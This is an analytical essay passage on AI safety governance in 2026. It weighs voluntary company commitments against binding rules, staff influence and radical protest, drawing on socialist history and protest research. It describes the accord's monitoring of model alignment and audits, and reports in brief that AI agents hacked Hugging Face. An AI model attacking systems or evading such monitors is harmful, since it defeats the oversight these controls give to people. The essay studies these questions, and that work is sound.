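The first public dispute over the law was about how to read a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Mahoney and Thelen would expect this kind of dispute, since loose wording lets a company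 keep a rule while changing the rule's effect.

The European rules go further. Since August 2025 developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Most leading American developers signed the code of practice, which gives them a way to show that they comply, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. By signing, Anthropic accepted a version of the rule it later removed from its own policy, although each company still proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

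In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the AI Act, including rules on AI used in hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. It left the main duties for general-purpose models on schedule. Companies had lobbied against both sets of rules, so this is modest evidence that a rule already in force is harder to change than one that has not yet taken effect.

Some binding rules disappeared quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A president can cancel an executive order alone, much as a company can rewrite its policy. In December 2025 Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which put California's SB 53 at risk.

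### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

Mascellino describes the agreement's four layers of controls. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, both during training and after release, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. A committee of independent directors should then receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

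The accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Its text leaves open the option of making the measures law later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's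 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord still adds something because Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed a coordinated slowdown, have now agreed to outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to embedded evaluators. If the audits become routine, Congress could make them compulsory without designing a system from scratch, just as California built on the companies' policies. But politicians could also treat the accord as a reason not to legislate.

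### Whether binding rules lasted better

Governments jointly obtained one of the promises in the table. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

| Commitment | Date | Binding? | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | No | Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 and dropped the promise in 2026 |
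| Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards | In use from May 2025 | No | Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before using it, then kept the safeguards |
| Biden's reporting order | October 2023 | Yes | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| OpenAI's limits on risky models | December 2023 | No | OpenAI added an exception for competition in 2025, but shelved GPT-6.1 in 2026 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | No | Anthropic removed the matching promise from its own policy |
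| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Yes | The Commission proposed delaying other rules but kept the main duties on schedule |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | It took effect on time, and the federal government threatened state AI laws |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | The first deadlines fall on 31 December |

Binding rules have done slightly better than promises, but the evidence in the table is weak. It covers eight commitments, several of which overlap, and a few companies over little more than three years. The European rules are 16 months old and SB 53 is 11 months old. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, so it would have seemed to be holding at either of those ages.

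How hard a commitment is to keep explains the results about as well as its legal force does. Companies have kept the easy measures, such as publishing policies and filtering dangerous questions, whether or not a law required them. They weakened the harder promises, above all the promise to stop. SB 53 looks durable partly because it requires little that the companies were not already doing. The European rule is the only binding one in the table that could require an expensive stop, and no developer is publicly known to have stopped because of it.

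Rules also seem to last longer when more people must agree to remove them. One president ended the reporting order, and one company ended the promise to pause. The Commission would have to persuade the European Parliament and most member governments before it could weaken the European rules. So people who distrust a government or a company often want its concessions in a form it can't withdraw alone.

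So far the record supports Bernstein on reforms that require little sacrifice from companies and Luxemburg on those that require a lot. This is a problem for gradualists, because the reforms that would matter most in an emergency require a lot. British health care survived Thatcher despite its great cost because so many voters used it, whereas very few people would notice if a company quietly raised the threshold at which it had promised to stop.

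### What would settle it

The most telling event would be a company giving up a lead because a rule required it to. Suppose a developer finishes a model that customers want, but a regulator or independent auditor finds its safeguards inadequate. A rival releases a similar model, and the developer still waits several months because breaking the rule would hurt it more than waiting. Internal documents showing that its managers had wanted to release the model would make the evidence much stronger. The GPT-6.1 case falls short of this because OpenAI was applying its own standard and had a replacement within weeks.

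Luxemburg's view would gain support if a developer rewrote its framework under SB 53 to release a model that the old version would have blocked, and California could do nothing about it. The law could also weaken through drift, which would be harder to see. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, it could cover fewer of them each year without anyone voting to weaken it. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the legislature's response will show whether it is willing to keep the law current.

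The accord will provide evidence sooner. The important tests are whether any auditor reports a serious failure in 2027, whether the public learns of it, and whether the company delays a model as a result. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is easy, so it will be weak evidence.

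## Whether insiders change the company or the company changes them

A company that can rewrite its own safety rules will keep the costly ones only if people inside it are willing to fight for them. In 1899, when Alexandre Millerand became the French minister of commerce, socialists first argued seriously about reformers working inside institutions.

### Millerand in office

France was in crisis over Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer whom a military court had wrongly convicted of spying. Many republicans feared a coup, and a new prime minister, Pierre Waldeck-Rousseau, formed a broad cabinet to defend the republic. Millerand joined it on 22 June. Brie and Schütrumpf (2021) note in *The Millerand Case* that one of his colleagues was General Gaston de Galliffet, who had helped crush the Paris Commune, the workers' government of 1871.

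According to the Platypus Affiliated Society (2025), Millerand defended his decision as a socialist one, arguing that socialists were republicans and so ought to protect democracy against reactionaries. Luxemburg (1901) condemned the decision in *The Socialist Crisis in France* as a betrayal that followed from Bernstein's ideas.

Millerand did achieve reforms. A law of March 1900 cut the working day to eleven hours at once, and to ten by 1904, in workshops where men worked alongside women and children. Firms with state contracts had to pay the going wage and give a weekly day off. But until the ten-hour limit took effect, the law also let children in those workshops work an hour longer than before. Millerand stayed in the cabinet after gendarmes shot strikers dead at Chalon-sur-Saône in June 1900.

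The Second International debated his case that September. Kautsky drafted a compromise that allowed a socialist to join such a government as a temporary and "dangerous expedient". Most of the party had to approve, and the minister had to remain "the delegate of his party" and resign if the government took sides against workers. Delegates adopted the compromise by 29 votes to 9, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *Paris Congress, September 23–27, 1900*. Four years later the International removed the exception and ruled that socialists "could accept no share in the government within capitalist society". A rival motion to reaffirm Kautsky's compromise failed in a 21–21 tie, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *Amsterdam Congress, August 14–20, 1904*.

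Millerand's party had expelled him by then. He moved steadily to the right, became prime minister in 1920, helped defeat a national rail strike that spring, and was president of France until 1924. But he was already one of the most moderate French socialists when Waldeck-Rousseau picked him, so his career isn't a clear case of an institution changing a reformer.

Aristide Briand changed more. At the 1900 congress he spoke for the minority that favoured the general strike. Ten years later, as prime minister, he broke a rail strike by drafting the strikers into the army. Even Jules Guesde, who in 1900 had sponsored a complete ban on joining such cabinets, joined one when war broke out in 1914.

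### Michels's iron law

The sociologist Robert Michels, a member of the German party from 1902 to 1907, thought careers like these had a common cause. He made the argument in *Political Parties* (1911), and the excerpts in Michels's *Oligarchy* (1966) give his reasoning.

Michels starts by pointing out that ten thousand members can't meet in one hall or negotiate with an employer, so they choose delegates. At first the members control these delegates closely. One league of Italian farm workers made its negotiator collect every member's signature before he could open wage talks. As the work becomes more complicated, members need delegates who understand law and budgets, and start paying them to do the job full time.

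The officials then acquire skills and positions that they want to protect. From 1906 the German party ran a school in Berlin for future officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 40 had to return to manual labour, and Michels noticed that such people tended to resent it. Those who got posts became hard to replace, and after a few years they regarded the posts as their property. They could strengthen their position by offering to resign. In 1906, 24 of Italy's 27 socialist deputies resigned in a dispute with party members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

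In the last step, officials whose living depends on the organisation avoid anything that might endanger it. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* says that the German party's small elite came to treat the organisation as an end in itself instead of a means to revolution. The party's vote for war credits in 1914 fits this well, since many deputies feared for the party's survival.

Michels called his conclusion a law: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." The best-known counterexample is the American printers' union. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* describes a 1956 book about the union as an extended rebuttal of Michels. The printers had two permanent parties that regularly replaced each other in office. Union officials earned about as much as the members did, so losing an election did them little harm.

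Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, studied American union branches that had returned to radical tactics after decades of caution. The branches that changed had usually lost their old leaders in a crisis and brought in organisers with experience in other movements. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties tend to come under their officials' control, which is easier to defend than an iron law.

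Michels's theory fits frontier companies better than it fits their safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a stated purpose, and both now have thousands of people whose jobs depend on the company's survival. Safety researchers depend less on their jobs than Michels's officials did, because they can find other well-paid work instead of returning to a factory. The printers had similar options, but unlike the printers, many safety researchers own shares in their company.

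### Whom the insider answers to

Daniel Colascione has compared Alexander's *Against SURA* with the chapter of Lenin's *Left-Wing Communism* on working in reactionary trade unions. Alexander and Lenin do give the same basic warning, that people who leave a compromised institution hand it to someone worse.

The comparison fails on the question Kautsky raised in 1900. Lenin's militants answered to a party outside the union, whereas a safety researcher answers to a manager at the company, which also sets her pay. No outside body can tell her when to object or leave. Alexander has kept Lenin's advice to stay inside but has no equivalent of the discipline that Lenin thought made staying safe.

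Lenin also told communists to use tricks and hide their aims if that was the only way to remain in a union. An employee who did the same at an AI company would give the company a good reason to keep safety staff away from important decisions.

Discipline from outside had its own dangers. From 1928 the Communist International told its members in several countries to build separate revolutionary unions, nearly the opposite of Lenin's advice. Many obeyed because they were still loyal to the party, which had changed under Stalin.

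An embedded evaluator, who works among the staff but answers to an outside organisation, is the closest thing an AI company has to Kautsky's delegate. Unlike Millerand, though, evaluators have no share in the decisions.

### Ngo's charge against the pragmatists

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, thinks the companies have already changed the people who joined them to make AI safe. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did much to start the race they feared.

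His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers worked on this at OpenAI as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. The training also made the models much better products. OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained this way to one over a hundred times its size, and ChatGPT came from the same research. Alignment researchers then helped build similar assistants at DeepMind and Anthropic.

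Ngo blames a style of reasoning that he calls pragmatic alignment. Its followers justify each project by its likely effect on the future, but such effects are so uncertain that a clever person can defend almost anything this way. They also rarely criticise powerful people who misuse such arguments. For example, Sam Altman defended fast progress on algorithms by saying that it would prevent a more sudden jump later, when computing power became plentiful. He then set out to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would make computing power plentiful sooner. Ngo had believed Altman's argument. Ngo also admits that he once voted down a post critical of the companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

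Christiano disputes the history. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise advanced AI, concedes more in a reply to Ngo. He says he follows much the same policy as Christiano did, and should change it if Christiano's work made things worse. But he thinks Ngo has counted the harms and left out the benefits, such as models that mostly don't cause havoc and whose written reasoning people can monitor. Ngo answers that nobody can reliably weigh the harms against the benefits, and that much of what went well was luck.

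Ngo can show that researchers who meant to put safety ahead of capabilities ended up advancing both, and that few of them said so at the time. But he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, so he can't show that they did more harm than good. He wants people to state publicly what would change their minds about working at a company, and to speak up when it happens.

Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, doubts that many people could live by this standard. In early 2023 his group thought of several ways to make language models more capable and kept them private. It got no credit for the papers it didn't write, and for the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks people seldom take a well-paid job they believe does harm. In his view, their beliefs shift until the job seems harmless or even helpful, and more intelligent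 people just find better excuses. Shlegeris holds nearly the opposite view, that bargaining with company staff keeps moderates accurate.

Another reply gives a small example of insiders changing a company. A former member of DeepMind's communications staff recalls that researchers asked about extinction had to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism. Months of lobbying inside the company relaxed this rule. The change affected what researchers could say in public, which was a much smaller concession for DeepMind than changing what it built.

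### OpenAI's board and its staff

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-lead of its team on aligning superintelligence. Within days he was among the more than 700 employees, out of about 770, who signed a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

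The staff had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the directors had also explained the dismissal very badly, so an employee who cared about safety could have thought it was arbitrary. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether the staff had stopped caring about safety, though it is better evidence for Michels's point about indispensable leaders.

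Sutskever and Jan Leike, the team's other leader, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

One departure that spring did change the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise his former employer, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

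### Resignations and the employees' letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in danger. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that he planned to write poetry. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, according to Huamani (2026), and said neither was acting responsibly. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He left two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

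Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared four days after Coxon resigned. The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but there were other pressures too. The day before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). AI agents had also recently hacked Hugging Face. Coxon may have made the essay earlier or bolder, but only people at Anthropic could say by how much.

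Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He wasn't on the safety staff and had been at Anthropic for only a few months. A newcomer leaving before he has a financial stake fits the prediction about insiders, although one case proves little.

One of Anthropic's senior scientists then agreed with him in public. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on Twin Cities PBS that the scientist put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This counts against the idea that insiders come to think their work is harmless. But the scientist remained at Anthropic, so someone can share an objector's beliefs and still work for the company.

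The July statement on pacing shows how widespread such worries had become. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public, and the current OpenAI employees among them all stayed anonymous. Two years later more than a thousand signed the pacing statement, so working at an AI company had clearly not made all of them stop worrying.

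Signing it was easy, however, because it contained no threat to stop work. Amodei seems to have signed too, since Il Sole 24 Ore lists him and Coxon among the supporters of what appears to be the same appeal. If he did, the appeal can't show whether his staff would oppose him.

Marks calls the idea that safety-minded staff can exert political pressure "currently weak". In his experience Anthropic's leaders respond to good arguments, and he doesn't think they need to be threatened. He adds that if they have fooled him about this, they would probably fool others who joined. He also expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI's safety staff did help stop GPT-6.1, but they did so under the company's own standards.

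### Shares

Anthropic's flotation in November gave its employees a daily price for their shares. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and holds shares worth $5 million. If delaying a model cuts the share price by 10 per cent, she loses a year's salary on paper. She may still support the delay, but she now has a personal reason to hope that the case for it is weak.

The flotation could also make staff more independent. Someone who has sold enough shares to retire can resign without fear, which was much harder when the shares were difficult to sell. If many safety staff leave with public warnings once they can sell, money was probably keeping them quiet. If they stay and object more openly, the flotation will have strengthened them.

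Many employees have promised to give shares away, and Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth. This weakens the motive of personal gain, but a donor who wants to fund malaria nets or safety research still benefits from a higher share price. The money may also influence people outside the company. One commenter on Ngo's post expects the donations to go to those who already have status or who court the donors. Safety organisations that hope for grants from Anthropic's staff would then have a reason to criticise Anthropic less.

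### Who is left to ask

Employees who adapt to a company are more likely to stay than those who object, so a survey of long-serving staff can be badly misleading. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, half of them critical of its plans. Each year 30 per cent of the critics and 10 per cent of the others leave, and nobody joins or changes their mind. After three years about 17 critics and 36 others remain. The critics' share has fallen from 50 to 32 per cent, which an outsider might take as evidence that the company had won people over.

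The public record is skewed the other way. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, and journalists write about those who leave in protest. People who turned down a job on principle hardly appear. Kulveit observes that Kokotajlo is known for his integrity partly because he joined OpenAI first, and that he would have gone unnoticed if he had refused to join.

If a company's critics are leaving, it needs to protect people who object, but if working there is changing their minds, it might do better to limit how long anyone serves on a safety team. To find out which is happening, an outside body would have to question the same people when they join, every year they stay and after they leave. It would ask what they would refuse to do and what would make them resign, then check what they did if those situations arose. Researchers who declined a job offer from the company would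 provide a comparison, since their views might also soften over the same years even though it doesn't pay them.

Records of decisions would be more informative than opinions. A company could let evaluators see every formal objection to a release, how long the objector had worked there, and whether managers changed anything as a result. The dates when employees' shares vest would help too. If objections jumped soon after those dates, with no change in the models, the shares had probably been discouraging people from speaking. METR should ask the same questions of the six people it has sent to Anthropic, who share offices with the staff and may come to adopt their views.

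## Whether radical pressure helps reformers

The radical flank effect is the change, for better or worse, that a movement's radicals cause in support for its moderates. Safety staff who can't stop a dangerous model themselves may get help from people outside the company, including people whose demands they reject. When campaigners call for a halt, admitting an embedded evaluator looks like a modest concession. But campaigners can also embarrass the moderates, or provoke a government into cracking down on radicals and moderates alike.

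Radicals could help reformers by frightening the people in power into making a deal or by making moderates look reasonable to the public. The evidence on fear comes mostly from the history of voting rights and the welfare state, while the evidence on public opinion comes from experiments and surveys.

### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled European parliaments gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that they did it to prevent revolution. The rich would have lost less by keeping power and handing out money, but the poor had little reason to believe the money would continue. A threat of revolution is temporary, and once it passes, an elite that still sets the taxes can stop paying. Extending the vote makes the promise of continued redistribution believable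 because the poor then set the taxes themselves.

Suppose a worker earns 40 a year, and the elite can add at most 20 by taxing itself. A revolution would destroy some wealth but leave each worker with 50 a year for good. Workers with the vote would get 60 every year. Without it, they get 60 in years when a revolution is possible and 40 in all other years. Let q be the chance that any future year is a dangerous one, and suppose workers value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. The present year then counts for a tenth of the total and the future for nine tenths. Averaged over time, the elite's offer is worth:

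0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (40 + 20q) = 42 + 18q

If danger returns in one year out of five, the offer is worth 45.6. Workers would do better by revolting, so the elite has to extend the vote. If danger returns in three years out of five, the offer is worth 52.8 and workers accept it. The elite prefers this to extending the vote because it pays only in the dangerous years. Workers accept the offer only if q, the share of years in which danger returns, is above about 44 per cent.

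A movement that poses a constant threat may therefore win money but not political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while a narrow elite kept control. Britain and France, where the threat was less constant, extended the vote.

British history fits the model quite well. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote, but the House of Commons saw no need. A recession followed, and in July 1866 there were riots in Hyde Park. The next year Parliament increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Earl Grey, then prime minister, had said of the 1832 reform, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", but he was trying to persuade landowners, so he had good reason to talk about revolution whatever his motives were.

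In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested the theory that the threat of revolution leads governments to extend the vote, using European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, because a country's own voting reforms are unlikely to have caused those events. They found strong support for the theory.

The model's weakest assumption is that nobody can take the vote back. France took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Saxony's rulers weakened the votes of poorer men in the 1890s. Concessions that give people power are harder to reverse, but governments can still reverse them.

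### The Bolshevik Revolution and the eight-hour day

Norway's parliament rejected proposals for an eight-hour working day before the First World War and again in 1915, then passed one unanimously in 1919. Between 1915 and 1919, the Bolsheviks took power in Russia and radicals took over the Norwegian Labour Party, which joined Lenin's Communist International. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen, 2022) attributes parliament's change to fear of revolution.

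Norwegian speeches, newspapers and archives contain direct evidence that fear of revolution encouraged reform. The leader of the main employers' federation said it would have to abandon some of its old principles. Fredrik Stang, a leading conservative, wrote in December 1918 that the country had to choose between electoral reform and civil war, and parliament introduced proportional representation the following year. Politicians also promised plans for the social ownership of industry. When the fear faded in about 1923, Norway kept the reforms parliament had already passed, but politicians dropped promises they had not yet enacted.

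Rasmussen and Knutsen tested whether other countries followed the same pattern. They judged how much each country's elite had to fear by whether Leon Trotsky had invited a radical group from that country to Moscow in January 1919 to found the International. Across 87 countries, the legal working week in 1919 was 10.8 hours shorter where he had invited a group, and 11.4 hours shorter after adjusting for income and population. Much of this gap reflects whether a country had a law at all, because they counted countries with no legal limit as having a 72-hour week. But countries with an invited group were also about 40 percentage points more likely to pass a law cutting hours that year.

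The main rival explanation is that governments owed something to the people who had fought in the First World War. When Rasmussen and Knutsen allowed for the share of the population in the armed forces, their estimate fell only from 10.8 hours to 10.0. The explanation also fits Norway poorly, because Norway stayed neutral in the war.

A more serious problem with the measure is that Trotsky invited groups from countries where revolution looked possible, and strong labour movements in those countries might have won shorter hours anyway. The gap had already reached six hours in 1917, before the International existed, and the result was not statistically significant outside Europe. Fear probably caused some of the ten-hour gap, but not all of it. The Norwegian records are better evidence that fear had any effect.

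### Reform and repression together

The same Norwegian politicians who shortened the working day also acted against the radicals. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, describe a double strategy of reforms to strengthen the moderate socialists and repression to weaken the revolutionaries. Bismarck had combined the two a generation earlier, banning socialist organisations in 1878 and introducing workers' insurance in the 1880s.

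In Italy, concessions gave way to repression. Engineering workers gained the eight-hour day in February 1919, and in September 1920 hundreds of thousands of workers occupied their factories. Frightened landowners and industrialists then gave money to Fascist squads, which burned union offices and beat up socialists, including moderates. Mussolini became prime minister in October 1922 and later abolished free unions. In Hungary, a communist government lasted 133 days in 1919. The conservatives who replaced it reduced the electorate in 1922 and brought back open voting in most of the countryside, so employers there could see how their workers voted.

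A government can shorten the working week and jail union leaders at the same time, so a study of working hours can miss such repression. One difference between Norway and Italy is that Norway's moderates were able to make a deal. Italy had moderate socialists too, but their party would not let them join a government.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

Public opinion is easier to test than fear, because researchers can show people the same moderate group next to different radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that did this with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

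In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, a moderate demand, and others read that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The tactics described also varied, from peaceful marches to damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

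Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the second from 69.3 to 73.2 and made people more willing to sign its petitions or attend its events. Radical demands made no difference. The animal rights experiment gave a similar result. In both experiments, support for the moderates rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation, while the groups that used radical tactics lost support. Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour this result, because people who read about two groups in quick succession are likely to contrast them.

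A British survey found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund supports climate activism, so it has an interest in the result. An early account of the survey, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, reports a sample of 1,415 people and links the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But a United Nations climate summit was also in the news that month, and the survey had no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to the protests.

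Newer experiments are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment with 8,001 people in France. Extreme tactics reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme tactics reduced support further, and moderates did not benefit. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, radicals helped a moderate group only when it distanced itself from them.

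Other researchers found less damage to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies by Nylund and colleagues of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against climate action. Joly found much the same for protests that block roads. Across the studies, radical tactics make the radicals unpopular. Moderates gain a little at best, and in the largest of these experiments they gained nothing.

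Radical pressure can affect policy and the treatment of protesters as well as public opinion. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in 2025, saying it had won its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences. By then Parliament had passed stricter protest laws, and in 2024 a court had sentenced one of the group's founders to five years in prison. British politicians, like the Norwegians in 1919, could give way on policy while punishing the people who had demanded the change.

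### Whether AI safety needs a mass movement

In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical demands made with peaceful tactics did not make moderates more popular. This weakens the hope that calls for a halt will help moderates, because PauseAI makes a radical demand but forbids its members to break the law. Calls for a halt might still influence executives who fear that a government will listen, even if they don't change public opinion of the moderates.

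Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued in September 2025 that a mass movement would do more harm than good. He thinks radicals help moderates only when the public can clearly tell them apart, and he doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. Opponents would then blame research organisations for the protesters' worst moments.

He also thinks AI safety is a poor subject for a mass movement because its demands keep changing. A campaign built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be useless. Road safety campaigners can count deaths as they move from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners have no similar way to tell whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects that without such a measure the movement will drift towards easier causes, such as hostility to technology companies in general.

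He also worries that organisers would discredit existing support. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks senators voted this way because they believed opposition to the ban was genuine, and that they would have dismissed it if safety donors had paid to organise it. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as young people or artists.

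Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the opposite case. It reports that a San Francisco protest that March drew at most a couple of hundred people, while an industry-backed political network claimed to have raised $140 million. In one poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate anyway, and that those who have organised will shape the result. He would build a coalition around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and use those concerns to introduce people to the risk of extinction.

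Leicht's case is strongest on technical details, because a crowd can't easily campaign to change how evaluators measure a model's ability to do research. But the Senate vote partly supports McCoy, since politicians backed by angry voters stopped the ban after expert advice alone had failed to. Small safety groups could stay separate from a broad coalition and still benefit from it, which would meet the condition that both Leicht and the Austrian experiment suggest.

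### Using job losses to win a ban

The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, go further than McCoy. They want to use anger about lost jobs to win an international ban on advanced AI research. Unions have members in many countries and a reason to act that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction. Business owners who fear ruin might join them.

The plan depends on sudden job losses. If AI replaces workers slowly, Sterri and Skjelbred expect elites to calm them with small concessions, and workers to blame themselves for not retraining. They write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and so suggest that, for now, it might make sense to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects.

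They draw the socialist parallel themselves, asking in a footnote whether socialists should oppose reforms that help workers but also pacify them. Luxemburg said no, because she thought workers learned to fight by winning such reforms. German history also counts against the idea that misery helps the left. Between the elections of 1928 and November 1932, as unemployment soared, the Communists' share of the vote rose from 11 to 17 per cent, but the Nazis' rose from under 3 to 33 per cent, and the Nazis went on to destroy the unions.

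Sterri and Skjelbred recognise this danger and call their strategy ethically dubious. They add that people who did nothing to protect workers would struggle to lead them, so one part of the safety community would have to speed up automation while another organised the victims. If anyone found out, the plan would probably collapse.

They also need mass unemployment to arrive before AI becomes dangerous. They expect this because investors want to see profits from each generation of models before paying for the next. But companies already use their own models for AI research, so a dangerous system could emerge inside a company while most people still have their jobs. Workers who have been replaced by AI also can't strike, although they can vote. A version without the deliberate harm, in which unions demand both protection for workers and limits on AI, would avoid the worst of these problems.

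### Threats and violence

Late in 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist allegedly made. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives' home addresses. PauseAI, whose public chat forum he had reportedly used, condemned the attack and all violence.

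The experiments on protest are a poor guide to such attacks. The stone-throwing radicals in Simpson and colleagues' study were an invented group described in a short text. A real attack puts people in danger, brings in the police and can dominate the news for weeks. CREST's *Social movement theory perspectives* (2025), a review from a British centre for security research, concludes that violence may eventually lead a movement to demobilise. That would hurt moderates who depend on ordinary people turning up.

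Transformer found many people online celebrating the attack on Altman's home. Their comments showed dislike of rich executives, not support for evaluators or a treaty. No safety concession is known to have followed the attack, and it gave opponents a way to discredit peaceful campaigners, as Leicht had feared.

### Why company leaders backed pacing

Several kinds of pressure came before the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported a slowdown in September 2026.

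| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Protesters gather outside Anthropic's office to oppose the AI race |
| 10 April | Someone attacks Altman's home |
| July | 1,171 employees of frontier companies call for tools to slow automated AI development |
| By early September | A swarm of AI agents has attacked Hugging Face |
| 7 September | OpenAI's chief scientist says he expects developers to slow down voluntarily |
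| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and other leaders soon back its direction |

Protest does not explain the timing well, because the March crowd was small and the companies kept racing for another six months. But campaigners were by then asking chief executives to promise a pause if everyone else did the same, so they may have made the idea of a joint slowdown more familiar.

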